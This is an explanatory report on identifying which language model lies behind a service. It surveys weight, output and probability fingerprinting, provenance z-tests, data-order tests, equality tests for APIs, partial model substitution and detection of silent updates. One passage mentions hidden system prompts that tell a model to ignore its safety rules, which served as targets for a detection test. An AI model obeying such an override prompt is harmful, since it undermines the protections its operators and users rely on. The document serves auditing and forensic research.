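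AdaptPrint starts with a question that suits the service, such as one about invoices for Calder's. It gives the first part of the service's reply to each candidate model, has the candidate continue it, and compares the continuation with the rest of the real reply. A long passage of a model's own writing influences what it writes next more than a short question does, so the hidden system prompt has less effect on the continuation. AdaptPrint also compares the candidates' direct answers and their answers to a follow-up question. With three starting questions per service, it was right 80.6% of the time.

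### Drawing a set answer from one model

*TRAP* (2024) describes a way to check for one particular model. Suppose Northfield writes the prompt "Give me a random three-digit number" and chooses 314 as the target. Northfield has Heron's weights, so it can run a program that repeatedly alters a string of characters at the end of the prompt, keeping the changes that make Heron more likely to answer 314, until Heron does so reliably. Another model given the same prompt should answer 314 about once in 1,000 tries if its choices are random.

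Northfield then sends the finished prompt to Calder's service. One reply of 314 would be good evidence that the service is built on Heron, and matches on three separately chosen targets would be very hard to explain by chance. Unlike a planted fingerprint, this method changes nothing in Heron, so Northfield can use it after release.

Fine-tuning or a new system prompt can disturb the fine details of Heron's responses that the prompt exploits. The altered string also looks unnatural, so a service can easily filter it out. Shao and colleagues list unnatural queries among the known vulnerabilities of black-box methods. Preparing the prompts is also slow. Shao and colleagues took about three hours to check four models with TRAP and little more than a minute with LLMmap.

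### Counting how often two models agree

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent directly. They send the same T short, random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, and record only the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The similarity score is

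μ = (prompts on which both models give the same first token) ÷ T.

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because even unrelated models often agree. The researchers therefore calculate the same score between the suspect and a set of control models, which are models of a similar kind that are not its ancestors. A z-test checks whether the possible parent agrees with the suspect more often than control model i does. In its usual form it is

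z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √[2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ T],

where p̄ is the average of μ and μᵢ. The test declares a match only if the parent beats every control. Making many comparisons raises the risk of a lucky result, so the researchers require smaller p-values for most of them. With ten controls, the clearest comparison needs a p-value of at most 0.005 and the closest one needs 0.05.

Suppose Heron agrees with a suspect on 37% of prompts and the closest control agrees on 34%. With 1,000 prompts, z is 1.40 and the p-value is 0.08, which is too high to declare a match. With 3,000 prompts, the same percentages give a z of 2.43 and a p-value of 0.008, which is low enough to declare one.

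Nikolić and colleagues used more than 600 popular models from Hugging Face. One set had 10 base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 derivatives. The other had 57 base models and 383 derivatives, all under 1 billion parameters. They report precision (the share of declared matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true derivatives that the test matches to the right parent).

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
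|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. The true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases for the larger models and 89% for the smaller ones, so recall had little room to improve.

Testing with more prompts identified more derivatives but reduced precision, because the larger sample made the test sensitive enough to detect small but real similarities between models with no common ancestor. The z-test can rule out chance as the reason two models agree, but they may agree because they were trained similarly rather than because they share an ancestor.

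The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues picked four controls at random, fewer than 10% of declared matches among the smaller models were correct. Many of those models were specialised, and a medical model will agree with another medical model more than with four general ones. Using a relative of the tested model as a control causes the opposite error. If Northfield used Heron-Legal as a control when testing Heron-Ledger, the siblings might agree with each other as often as Heron-Ledger agrees with Heron, and the test would fail to show that Heron-Ledger is derived from Heron.

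Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. They also note that the service must either return its most likely token or let the examiner find it by asking repeatedly. Choosing prompts on which known models disagree gave similar accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000.

### LeaFBench

These error rates come from different models and questions, so they are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench, a benchmark that tests methods on the same set of models. It contains 149 versions of seven base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, covering 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications, such as fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation, change the weights. Others change only how the model runs, such as system prompts, randomness settings, retrieved documents and deliberate interference with the questions or answers.

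Thirteen of the models serve as possible sources: six base models and the official instruction-tuned versions of all seven. (Instruction tuning is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into one that follows requests.) Comparing each source with all 149 versions gives 1,937 pairs. These are the results for the November 2025 version of the benchmark:

| Method | What it compares | AUC, all pairs | Derivatives found at a 1% false match rate | AUC, fine-tuned models |
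|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Standard-deviation curves of weights | 0.995 | 99% | 0.981 |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94% | 0.984 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% | 0.843 |
| Gradient | Responses to small internal disturbances | 0.798 | 37% | 0.731 |
| TRAP | Set answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 23% | 0.619 |
| Model Equality Testing | Whether answers follow the same distribution | 0.654 | 36% | 0.505 |
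| LLMmap | Answers to eight questions | 0.632 | 25% | 0.535 |
| SEF | Average meaning of answers | 0.581 | 28% | 0.542 |

The first four methods need access to the model's internals, while the last four are black-box methods that use only its answers. The best black-box method, TRAP, ranked a true derivative above an unrelated model only 71% of the time. The other three black-box methods did little better than guessing on fine-tuned models, which are the most important case in many disputes.

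A match from a black-box method can still be useful. Model Equality Testing detected 36% of derivatives at a 1% false match rate, so a match at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 36. A non-match is very weak evidence that a model is not a derivative, because the method misses 64% of real derivatives. An investigator could use a match as a reason to seek access to the weights but should not treat a non-match as clearing anyone.

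Black-box methods did much better when the source was an instruction-tuned model than when it was a base model. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, LLMmap's AUC was 0.810 with the instruction-tuned version as the source and 0.257 with the base model. An AUC of 0.257 means LLMmap usually ranked unrelated models above true derivatives. Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more random and varied answers, which leaves a weaker pattern to compare. This is a problem for Northfield, because Heron is a base model and most of its derivatives will have learned to answer quite differently from it.

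LeaFBench does not measure how well any method separates siblings, because it appears to count the whole lineage as a match. Its rule counts a pair as a match only if the suspect is a known derivative of the source. Read strictly, that would make another company's fine-tune of the Qwen2.5-7B base model a non-match to Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, since the two are siblings. But HuRef and PDF both had a perfect AUC for 12 of the 13 sources, which would be very difficult if siblings with nearly identical weights counted as non-matches. HuRef also separated matches from non-matches by almost the same distance whether the source was the base model or its instruction-tuned version, as it would if the same suspects counted as matches for both.

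### Newer black-box methods

Later methods have improved on these results but still fall well short of the weight comparisons. ZeroPrint, from Shao's group, makes small changes to a question and measures how the answers change. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further. It takes four coding questions and makes four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. It collects ten answers to every version, converts them to lists of numbers and averages them. Subtracting the average for the original question from the average for an altered one shows how the change affected the model's answers.

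This gives 16 reactions for each model, which the researchers scale to the same length. Some of each reaction is common to all 16, so they subtract the model's average reaction. If rᵢ is the source's reaction to change i, sᵢ is the suspect's, and r̄ and s̄ are the averages, the score is

τ = (1/16) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄).

The dot product multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, so the score is high when the same misspellings push both models' answers in the same direction. On LeaFBench, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and found 40% of derivatives at a 1% false match rate, compared with 0.720 and 37% for ZeroPrint. When Han and colleagues shuffled the order of one model's reactions, the AUC fell to 0.494, which confirms that the signal comes from comparing the two models' reactions to the same misspelling. LLM DNA, combined with a classifier trained on labelled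 examples, had a higher AUC of 0.806 but found only 29% of derivatives at the same false match rate. SetPrint would therefore be the better choice for someone who wants to avoid false accusations.

*DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy on an easier task, identifying which of 115 known models produced a set of answers when the right model is always on the list. The method collects four answers to each of 20 prompts and compares their distribution with that of stored answers from each model. It chose the right model 81% of the time by taking the nearest match and 90% with a trained classifier. Repeated answers are necessary because the randomness setting can change the answers as much as switching models does. By one measure, lowering that setting from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between two models in the same family.

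The method is much less reliable when the true model may be missing from the list. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known models, the nearest-match version also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones, wrongly naming each as one of the 115. An extra filter reduced this to 52%. Hu and colleagues say that claims about theft or ancestry need corroborating evidence and an appeal process.

### Why similar training looks like descent

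Shared training data is the main obstacle to inferring descent from behaviour, just as it was for comparisons of activations. In TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues gave 32 models 250 fixed prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model considered most likely to come next. For each prompt, they divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on either list. If A and B are the two lists, the score is

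J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

If two lists of 20 tokens share 13, they contain 27 different tokens, so their score is 13/27, or 0.48. Some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, so Wu and colleagues also calculated a corrected score by subtracting the overlap between answers to different prompts.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
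| Derivative and its documented base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Different sizes in the same lineage group | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

These results show that the effects of shared data and descent are hard to tell apart. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, and the correction almost closes the gap between them, so the results don't show that shared data has a stronger effect than descent.

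The three derivatives were also unusually heavily modified, since DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its base, well above 0.51, the highest score for any pair with identical data. A very high score therefore still suggests descent, but scores around 0.4 or 0.5 could come from either descent or identical data.

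All three pairs with identical data came from Pythia, a series that one organisation trained for research. To check whether the effect extended beyond that series, Wu and colleagues added models that other organisations had trained on the same text collection, the Pile. When they compared the tokens each model ranked highest in its final output, Cerebras's models had a corrected similarity of 0.35 to Pythia, even though they divide text into tokens differently. RWKV, which has a fundamentally different internal design, scored 0.43. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

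*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) also found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

As with the twin brothers, the strength of a match as evidence depends on the alternative explanation. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of Heron's derivatives, 1% of models trained on quite different text and 70% of models trained on Heron's data. If the only alternative is that the suspect model was trained on different text, a match has a likelihood ratio of 60 in favour of derivation. If the suspect's makers say they trained their own model on the same public data as Heron, the ratio is 0.86, so the match slightly favours their account.

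That defence is often plausible, because developers use many of the same public sources. An accuser who relies on similar outputs should therefore include control models trained on similar data. This is difficult when neither side publishes its training data. In most published tests, the controls are simply popular models from other developers.

### Testing for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of training examples to get around the problem of shared data. Developers normally shuffle their examples, so two companies that use the same text will almost certainly use it in different orders. A model also tends to memorize examples from late in training better than those from early on. If a suspect model has memorized Heron's training examples better the later they came in Heron's training, the fact that both developers used the same text cannot explain the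 pattern.

Northfield would carry out the test in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of n examples from Heron's training data and note when Heron saw each one.
2. Find out how probable the suspect model considers each example.
3. Divide by the probability that an unrelated model gives the same example, because some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the logarithms of these ratios and the times.

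If tᵢ is the time at which Heron saw example xᵢ, the statistic is

ρ = Spearman correlation of log[p_suspect(xᵢ) ÷ p_unrelated(xᵢ)] with tᵢ.

For an independent model, ρ should be close to zero. The formula

t = ρ × √[(n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

converts it to a statistic with a known distribution and so to a p-value. The effect on any one example is tiny, but Northfield has a huge number of examples to draw on. A correlation of only 0.02 across 100,000 examples gives a t of 6.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

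Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have published the training data in order. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. They also compared two Pythia models of the same size that were trained separately, one on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy in an unrelated order. The second model's data order correlated clearly with what that model had memorized, but hardly at all with what the first had memorized.

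Like the permutation test for weights, this test has a false match rate that can be calculated mathematically, so it doesn't need a collection of unrelated models. The guarantee holds only if Northfield shuffled its data at random and the suspect model's makers didn't use the same order. Publishing the order weakens this guarantee. Pythia models of different sizes were all trained on the same data in the same order, so the test could link two of them even though they share no weights.

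This test is harder to run in practice because it requires Heron's ordered training data, which normally only Northfield has. It also requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to chosen text. If Calder's service returns only words, Northfield has to estimate those probabilities from repeated answers.

A match would show that Heron-Ledger depends on Heron's training run, but Heron-Legal would match too, because both models retain what Heron memorized in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the test can use the order of a single stage of training. So in principle, Calder could use the order of its bookkeeping conversations to tell Heron-Ledger from Heron-Legal. But fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, so a faint correlation would be harder to detect.

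The researchers also devised tests for someone who has a piece of text but cannot query the model that wrote it. One test finds phrases in the text that match Northfield's training data and checks whether those matches come disproportionately from late in training. It needs several hundred thousand tokens.

Another needs only a few hundred, about the length of a long email. Northfield would repeat perhaps the last 1% of Heron's training several times, each time with the data in a new random order. If Heron produced the text, the original model should assign it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. The score is the difference between the original's result and the copies' average, divided by the copies' standard deviation. This could in principle link the email that Ashdown's agent sent to the roofer with Heron, but not with any particular derivative or agent.

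### What outputs reveal about distillation

The best-known sign of distillation is output that gives the wrong name for the model. Pasquini and colleagues found that SOLAR-10.7B's outputs identified it as GPT-3, and that outputs from openchat_3.5 and a Nous-Hermes model identified them as ChatGPT. They say the usual cause is training on another model's outputs, typically OpenAI's.

A wrong name in a model's output is weak evidence that a company deliberately distilled a particular model. People have posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that a developer can pick them up by accident while collecting web pages for training. Some of the wrong names are also hard to explain by distillation. One of Google's Gemma models was described in its own output as either GPT-3 or Jasper, a writing product, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B was described in its output as made by Google's laboratory DeepMind.

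Distillation also obscures which model supplied the student's starting weights. On the distilled models in LeaFBench, the four black-box methods had AUCs between 0.515 and 0.567, little better than guessing. HuRef and PDF, which test weights, both scored 1.000 on the same models. Weight tests cannot detect a teacher, so these students had almost certainly started from the source model's weights and then learned from some other model. The benchmark therefore shows that distillation from a new teacher can hide the source model from black-box tests, but it doesn't measure whether those tests can identify the teacher.

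TokenPrint, which compares predictions from inside the model, did better at finding the base models of DeepSeek's R1 students. It ranked the documented base among the two most similar models for all five students, but first for only one. The closest model to the 14-billion-parameter student was another R1 student, built on a different Qwen base. Their shared teacher could explain that, but so could the similarity between the two Qwen models. R1 was not among the candidates, so the experiment could not show whether the students most resembled their teacher.

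Shared mistakes, like the misread bamboo characters in the Llama3-V case, would be better evidence. A developer who suspects distillation could check the other model's outputs for rare mistakes that its own model makes and that do not appear in public text, though a match would not rule out copied weights.

The main public accusations of distillation in 2025 and 2026 relied more on account records than on tests of the models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish a test that outsiders could repeat. News reports at the time said Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million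 exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had connected the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and shared infrastructure.

Such records can show that someone collected a model's answers on a scale that ordinary use would not explain, which no test of the finished student can show. But they don't show that anyone trained a model on those answers, and outsiders cannot check them unless the accuser releases its logs. If Northfield accused a rival of distilling Heron, its best case would combine logs of the rival's queries with evidence that the rival's model repeats unusual mistakes Heron made in answering them.

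## Can outputs separate near-identical models?

Outputs can separate near-identical models if an examiner collects enough of them or can see the probabilities behind them. The number needed depends on how much the two models' answers differ. With only a single answer, there is a limit to how well any test can tell the models apart.

### The limit on any test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the service normally picks one at random. Suppose an examiner asks Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal whether Ashdown should pay an invoice today:

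| Answer | Heron-Ledger (P) | Heron-Legal (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 45% | +5 points |
| No | 30% | 33% | −3 points |
| Ask the supplier first | 20% | 22% | −2 points |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

d = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Here d is ½ × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02), or 0.05. The value of d is 0 when two models give every answer with the same probability and 1 when they never give the same answer.

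Now take any test that reads one answer and declares the service to be Heron-Ledger if the answer falls in some set A. Its true match rate is P(A) and its false match rate is Q(A), so

P(A) − Q(A) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)], adding up over the answers in A.

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the answers that Heron-Ledger gives more often, which here is only "Yes". Each column adds up to 100%, so the pluses must equal the minuses, and each side is half of the total difference. Therefore

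true match rate − false match rate ≤ d.

Deciding some of the answers by coin toss does not help, because the test then counts only a fraction of each difference. In the example, any test that recognises Heron-Ledger 80% of the time must also mistake Heron-Legal for it at least 75% of the time.

An examiner can get around the limit by collecting more answers. The next table is for a question with two possible answers, both close to 50%, and an examiner who wants a true match rate of 95% and a false match rate of 5%. The examiner then needs about 2.7 × (1 − d²) ÷ d² independent answers.

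| Total variation distance | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 268 |
| 0.05 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 million |

Halving the distance between two models roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell them apart. The number grows much more slowly if one model sometimes gives an answer that the other never gives. If such answers account for a distance of 0.01, 300 tries give a 95% chance of seeing one. This is one reason unusual mistakes, like the misread bamboo characters in the Llama3-V case, are such good evidence.

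The distance also depends on the question and on what the service reveals. If the probability of "Yes" is 50.0% for one model and 50.5% for the other, an examiner who sees only words needs about 108,000 answers. An examiner who can read the probabilities may need only a handful. Much recent research looks for questions that increase the distance, or uses services that return more than words.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

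Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, measured how much two models still differ when they have almost everything in common. They trained several models, changing one thing at a time. Each model then continued the opening 50 characters of a million web pages, and a smaller language model, trained as a classifier, tried to identify which model had written each text.

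| What differed between the models | Number of models | Correct by chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (six public 7-billion-parameter families) | 6 | 16.7% | 85.0% |
| Size, with the same training data | 3 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 3 | 33.3% | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 3 | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 3 | 33.3% | 39.9% |
| Order of the data during fine-tuning only | 3 | 33.3% | 40.3% |

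The seed determines both a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training data. The three models in the fourth row each had 1 billion parameters and scored about the same on standard tests, yet the classifier told them apart more often than chance. Counting words worked nearly as well as the trained classifier (44.5%), so most of the difference lay in how often each model used particular words.

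Training the classifier took a million texts from each model. In the comparison of the six families, each tenfold increase in the number of texts raised accuracy by about the same amount. A laboratory holding the weights of Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal could generate a million texts from each, but Ashdown could not, because it pays for every answer.

The 46% accuracy is for a single text, such as the roofer's one email, but once someone has trained the classifier, they can run it on as many texts as the suspect service produces. If the texts were independent and the classifier's wrong guesses split evenly between the other two models, its most common guess across about 75 texts would be the right model roughly 95% of the time.

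These differences may be fainter in commercial models, which are often trained on far more than 1 trillion tokens. Suzuki and colleagues trained most of their models on 100 billion tokens. As they extended training to 1 trillion, the classifier's accuracy fell, both for models with different starting weights and for models that had seen the data in a different order.

The last row of the table is closest to the problem of sibling models. Its three models started from the same weights and learned from the same fine-tuning examples, only in a different order. Heron-Ledger and Heron-Legal should be easier to separate because they learned from different examples. Successive versions of Heron-Ledger, retrained on nearly the same bookkeeping conversations, could be almost as hard to separate as the three models in that row.

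### How probabilities shift when a question is reworded

The method in *Beyond QA Matching*, called BReF, compares probabilities rather than text. It uses 971 multiple-choice questions and makes 13 small changes to each, such as adding a space, writing "(A)" for "A." or replacing "Which option" with "Choose the option". For each version it records the probability that the model gives to each of the four answers. The reaction to a change is

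r = log(probability after the change) − log(probability before it).

If the probability of answer A rises from 0.40 to 0.50, r is 0.22. Thirteen changes and four answers give 52 such numbers for each question. To compare two models, BReF selects the 25 questions on which both react most strongly, joins the reactions into one list of 1,300 numbers per model, and calculates

S = ½ × (1 + cosine similarity of the two lists).

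BReF uses the strength of the reactions to choose questions and their direction to calculate the score. A version that compared only strength found the right parent for 14 of 22 derivatives, while the version that included direction ranked the documented parent first for all 22. The best competing method in the same test, which reads a model's activations, identified 15.

The test included 19 candidate parents, many of them related to each other. With scores pooled across all the derivatives, true parents always scored higher than models from other families (AUC 1.000). The AUC was only 0.897 against other models from the same family.

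A perfect ranking and an imperfect AUC are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose two derivatives have these scores:

| Derivative | True parent | Another relative |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Y | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The true parent ranks first in both rows, so the ranking within each row is perfect. The AUC also compares scores from different rows, and X's other relative (0.97) scores higher than Y's true parent (0.93). A true parent scores higher than another relative in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. No single threshold would accept both parents and reject both relatives.

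BReF therefore works best when the examiner knows that the true parent is on the list.

The perfect ranking is also less certain than it looks. Twenty-two successes out of 22 are compatible with a true success rate of 87%. BReF found only 19 parents when it used 100 questions, or all 971, instead of the selected 25. When the researchers rearranged the answer options in three different ways, it found 20, 18 and 20. All of those errors involved Alibaba's Qwen models, the most crowded family in the test. In the worst arrangement, BReF found the parents of only four of the eight Qwen derivatives.

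BReF needs the probabilities of all four answers for each of 13,594 queries per model. An examiner who has the model can collect these in about seven minutes on a single graphics processor, but many commercial services do not return probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 710 working endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned probabilities. Estimating them from repeated answers would multiply an already large number of queries.

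### Model Equality Testing

A customer often wants to know whether a service is running the model it advertises, which is a simpler question than which model is its parent. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The examiner collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

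Their preferred statistic uses a kernel, a function that scores how alike two answers are. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = average k within the trusted answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two sets.

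If two trusted answers agree at 6 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 6, and a mixed pair agrees at only 5, the MMD is 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. To find out how large an MMD chance can produce, the examiner can draw many pairs of samples from the trusted model and calculate the MMD for each pair, or shuffle the labels on the answers and recalculate, as in the permutation test for weights.

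In these tests, a false alarm is a false non-match, because the test has flagged the genuine model as a substitute. A missed substitute is a false match. A test's power is the share of substitutes it catches, so its false match rate is 1 minus its power.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker against a version that stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32, a change that hardly affects the answers. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts were not about code.

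Among 13 models, the test caught every substitution except some between members of the Llama family, a pattern that resembles the results of the NIST twins test. It caught 76% of swaps between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 75% between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. A service advertised as Llama 3.1 8B has a 0.95 probability of passing the test if the claim is true and 0.24 if it is really running Llama 3 8B, so a pass favours the claim by only about 4 to 1.

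In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine and lowered the false alarm rate to 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, though chance would explain about one at most. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

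A failed test does not show that a provider swapped the model. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Llama 3 8B by about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo does, but its answers looked less varied than expected. Llama 3 8B itself could produce that result if its word choice were made less random.

Even trivial differences in output can lead a test to detect a difference between models. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the kernel test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it detected a difference every time. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test detected a difference only 21% of the time.

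Their own method, RUT, avoids comparing strings. For each prompt it takes one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy. It scores each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its words come, and finds the percentile of the service's answer among the other 100. If the models are the same, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n prompts, and r₍ᵢ₎ as the i-th smallest percentile, the unevenness is

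ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

RUT needs only 100 queries to the service, and they can be ordinary questions that a dishonest provider would not recognise as a test. Zhu and colleagues considered that a provider might send only some queries to the substitute, so they averaged the test's power over every possible share. The average power was between 39% and 64% against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was 5%, no more than the false alarm rate, so passing the test in those cases is no evidence that the service is running the full-precision model.

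Both tests check only whether a set of answers is typical of a model. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this from checking an answer against the random seed used to produce it. If Calder disclosed the seed, an examiner could rerun the model with the same random choices and compare the two answers token by token. A single answer would then provide far more evidence about the model, but the method depends on Calder's cooperation.

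### System prompts and sampling settings

An honest provider can add a system prompt, change the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), exclude unlikely words or penalise repetition. By Hu and colleagues' measure, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 changed a model's answers about as much as switching to a model from another family.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect even if the two models are very different. If the total variation distance between their output distributions is d, the distance between the honest service and the mixture is 0.1 × d, which cannot exceed 0.1 since d is at most 1.

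The researchers adjusted each test so that it would rarely flag an honest provider using any of 16 to 19 ordinary combinations of settings. With 200 requests, Model Equality Testing and RUT caught none of the services that diverted 10% of requests to a substitute. Both failed because a threshold high enough to allow for honest variation was also too high to detect the substitute. The researchers ran their own adapted versions of the two tests, neither of which was designed for such a broad range of settings.

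Their method, API-TAIL, is based on the idea that a change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. In support of this idea, Li and colleagues found that each of four similar-sized models, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers.

API-TAIL needs a local copy of the claimed model and works as follows:

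1. For every token in an answer, it calculates the surprise, s = −log(probability of that token under the claimed model).
2. It subtracts H, the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and combines the tokens into one score for the answer, z = Σ(s − H) ÷ √Σσ², where σ² is the expected variance of the surprise.
3. It finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift caused by honest settings.
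4. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. These are the shares of dishonest services it caught when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and 10% of answers came from something else:

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Long answers, default settings |
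|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect. In the last row, the detection rate reached only 7%, even with a quarter of the requests sent to the old model and twice as many queries. The same weights served by a different company were much easier to detect, so how a company runs a model can matter more than the test.

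Settings that the examiner did not anticipate caused false alarms. The developer's own endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B appears to penalise repetition. When the researchers left such penalties out of the list of honest settings, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

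An alarm set off by a new system prompt is an error if the examiner wants to know whether Calder is still using Heron-Ledger's weights, but correct if the examiner wants to know whether Calder changed the deployed version. Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, and RUT caught them 86% to 90% of the time on average. With any of these tests, an alarm alone does not show whether the weights or the instructions changed.

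### Detecting silent updates

A provider can change a service without telling anyone, sometimes without meaning to. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. To detect such changes, an examiner can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference and does not need a trusted copy of the model.

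Their method, log-probability tracking, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, mostly because a server processes each request alongside different ones. The method therefore takes ten readings from each period and averages the log probability of each token. The statistic is the average difference between the two periods:

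S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i before and after, and m is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether the difference is larger than the usual variation.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. Tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Tracking is more accurate and cheaper because it uses probabilities instead of words. Fine-tuning with a small adapter was harder to detect because it changed the weights hundreds or thousands of times less.

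In live use, the researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. To avoid false alarms, they required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, because no provider confirmed any, and two replied that they could not share details. The method flagged none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that random variation rarely triggers it.

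*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for services that return only words. B3IT sets the temperature to zero, so the service should always return its most likely token, and looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. On these prompts, small numerical variations determine which token the service returns. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time. The total variation distance between a 50–50 split and a single certain answer is 0.5, which is very large for such a small change.

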